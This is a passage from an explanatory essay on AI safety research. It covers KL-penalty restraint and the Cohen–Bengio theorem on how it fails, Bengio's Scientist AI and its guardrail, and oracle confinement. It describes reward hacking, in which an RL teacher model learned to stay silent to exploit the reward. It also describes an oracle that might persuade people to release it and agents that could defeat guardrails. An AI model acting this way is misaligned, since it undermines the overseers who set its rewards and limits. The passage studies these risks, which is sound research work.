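### Staying close to an imitator

Developers also restrain agents by keeping them close to trusted behavior. When they train a language model with rewards, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, which imitates human text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that training with this penalty is planning as inference, with the original model as the prior.

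*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this restraint can be weak. In an unfamiliar situation, a Bayesian imitator can't rule out behaviour that the person would never show, so the penalty for that behaviour is finite. It would be infinite if measured against the real person. Suppose the imitator gives the behaviour a probability of one in 22,000. An agent that does it every time then incurs a penalty of log 22,000, or about 10, and will still choose the behaviour if it earns 50 extra reward over the agent's lifetime.

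Their theorem generalises the argument. For every theory of how the person behaves, there is a twin theory in which the person behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then does whatever maximises the agent's reward. The twin's program is longer only by the code that describes the event and the reward. If that code takes 100 bits, the twin has 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the prior probability of the original, and data from before the event can't change that ratio because both theories predict it equally well. The agent can therefore switch to maximising reward after the event for a total penalty of about 69 nats, however long it goes on acting. More training data helps extremely slowly, because it only slightly increases the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet.

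In an experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total penalty per conversation was limited to either 10 or 20. With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used up most of the allowed penalty, and after them the original model also predicted more silence. Another language model judged the original teacher better in 89% of comparisons. The theorem assumes an idealised imitator that no one can build, so the experiment supports the mechanism but not the exact bound.

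Cohen and colleagues suggest a pessimistic imitator that uses the same list of plausible theories as the guardrail. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any theory on the list assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. If the true theory is on the list, an action the person would never take gets a probability of zero. But like the guardrail, the agent may refuse to act when the theories give different probabilities, and nobody has a practical way to compute the list for a large model.

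### From predictor to policy

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presented Scientist AI as an alternative to building agents. A year later, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the plan does include an agent, and that the confusion about this was partly due to how he had explained it. The system would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, and derive a policy from those estimates. This is planning as inference, with a learned network performing the inference.

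It also brings back the optimiser's curse, because a policy that searches thousands of plans will tend to find one whose harm the predictor underestimates. Bengio agrees that no guardrail can withstand an agent trained separately to defeat it. He proposes training the two together as one network that answers questions about both actions and harm. The network would also estimate its own uncertainty, and training would keep the policy away from plans whose harm estimates are unreliable.

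This could help if the network can estimate where it is likely to be wrong. But an error in the shared network that makes a plan look effective could also make it look harmless. Bengio said the mathematics for the predictor can be reused to give the agent the same kind of guarantee. The 2026 paper doesn't include that proof and leaves agents to future work.

### Is asking a question already an action?

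Researchers disagreed about whether a pure predictor would remain one before Scientist AI was proposed. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly confined system affects the world through its answers and might persuade people to release it. One of the paper's remedies is to restrict the system to a short list of answers that people consider safe. Bengio replies that earlier researchers assumed such a system would be trained with rewards for good predictions, which gives it an incentive to influence the future. Consequence invariance is meant to remove that incentive.

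Another objection is that a competitive system has to choose which experiments to run, which sources to search and what to compute, and that making these choices is already planning. Suppose a predictor can look up ten documents before it answers, and each one affects which is worth reading next. Choosing them well is a small POMDP, like the guessing game with 24 faces.

LawZero has given two rather different replies. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scientist AI* that the system runs no experiments. If two theories fit the past data equally well, it averages over them and doesn't try to find out which is right. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent built on the predictor could choose experiments by information gain, which is how much the result is expected to reduce uncertainty. A guardrail would reject harmful experiments, which is necessary because releasing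 a virus might be the most informative way to study it.

The 2026 paper adds conditions for using tools. Separate code that people can inspect would manage searches, and the search results would enter the predictor only as evidence. If a learned component chooses the searches, training must reward it only for more accurate answers. These rules keep the planning out of the predictor, but the theorem then doesn't cover the planning.

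The Explainer still chooses which statements the network considers. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that it need not be neutral because the network checks whatever it suggests. But the network can't check a statement that the Explainer never suggests. If the Explainer leaves out the one way an action could cause a disaster, the estimated risk may be too low even if every probability in the calculation is right. Tru-POMDP's kitchen robot had the same weakness with objects that were missing from its list of hypotheses.

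The most practical objection is that people will turn any useful predictor into an agent. Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, suggested to Bengio that someone could ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then take it. Bengio replied that demand for agents is a reason to build them from an honest predictor. He wants companies to add the guardrail to their existing agents first, which would reduce some risks and allow time for the rest. The episode's summary, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, mentions critics who expect the approach to be less solid in practice and to arrive too late. Bengio concedes that there is no guarantee it will work, and that anyone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. He looks to international agreements to address that problem.
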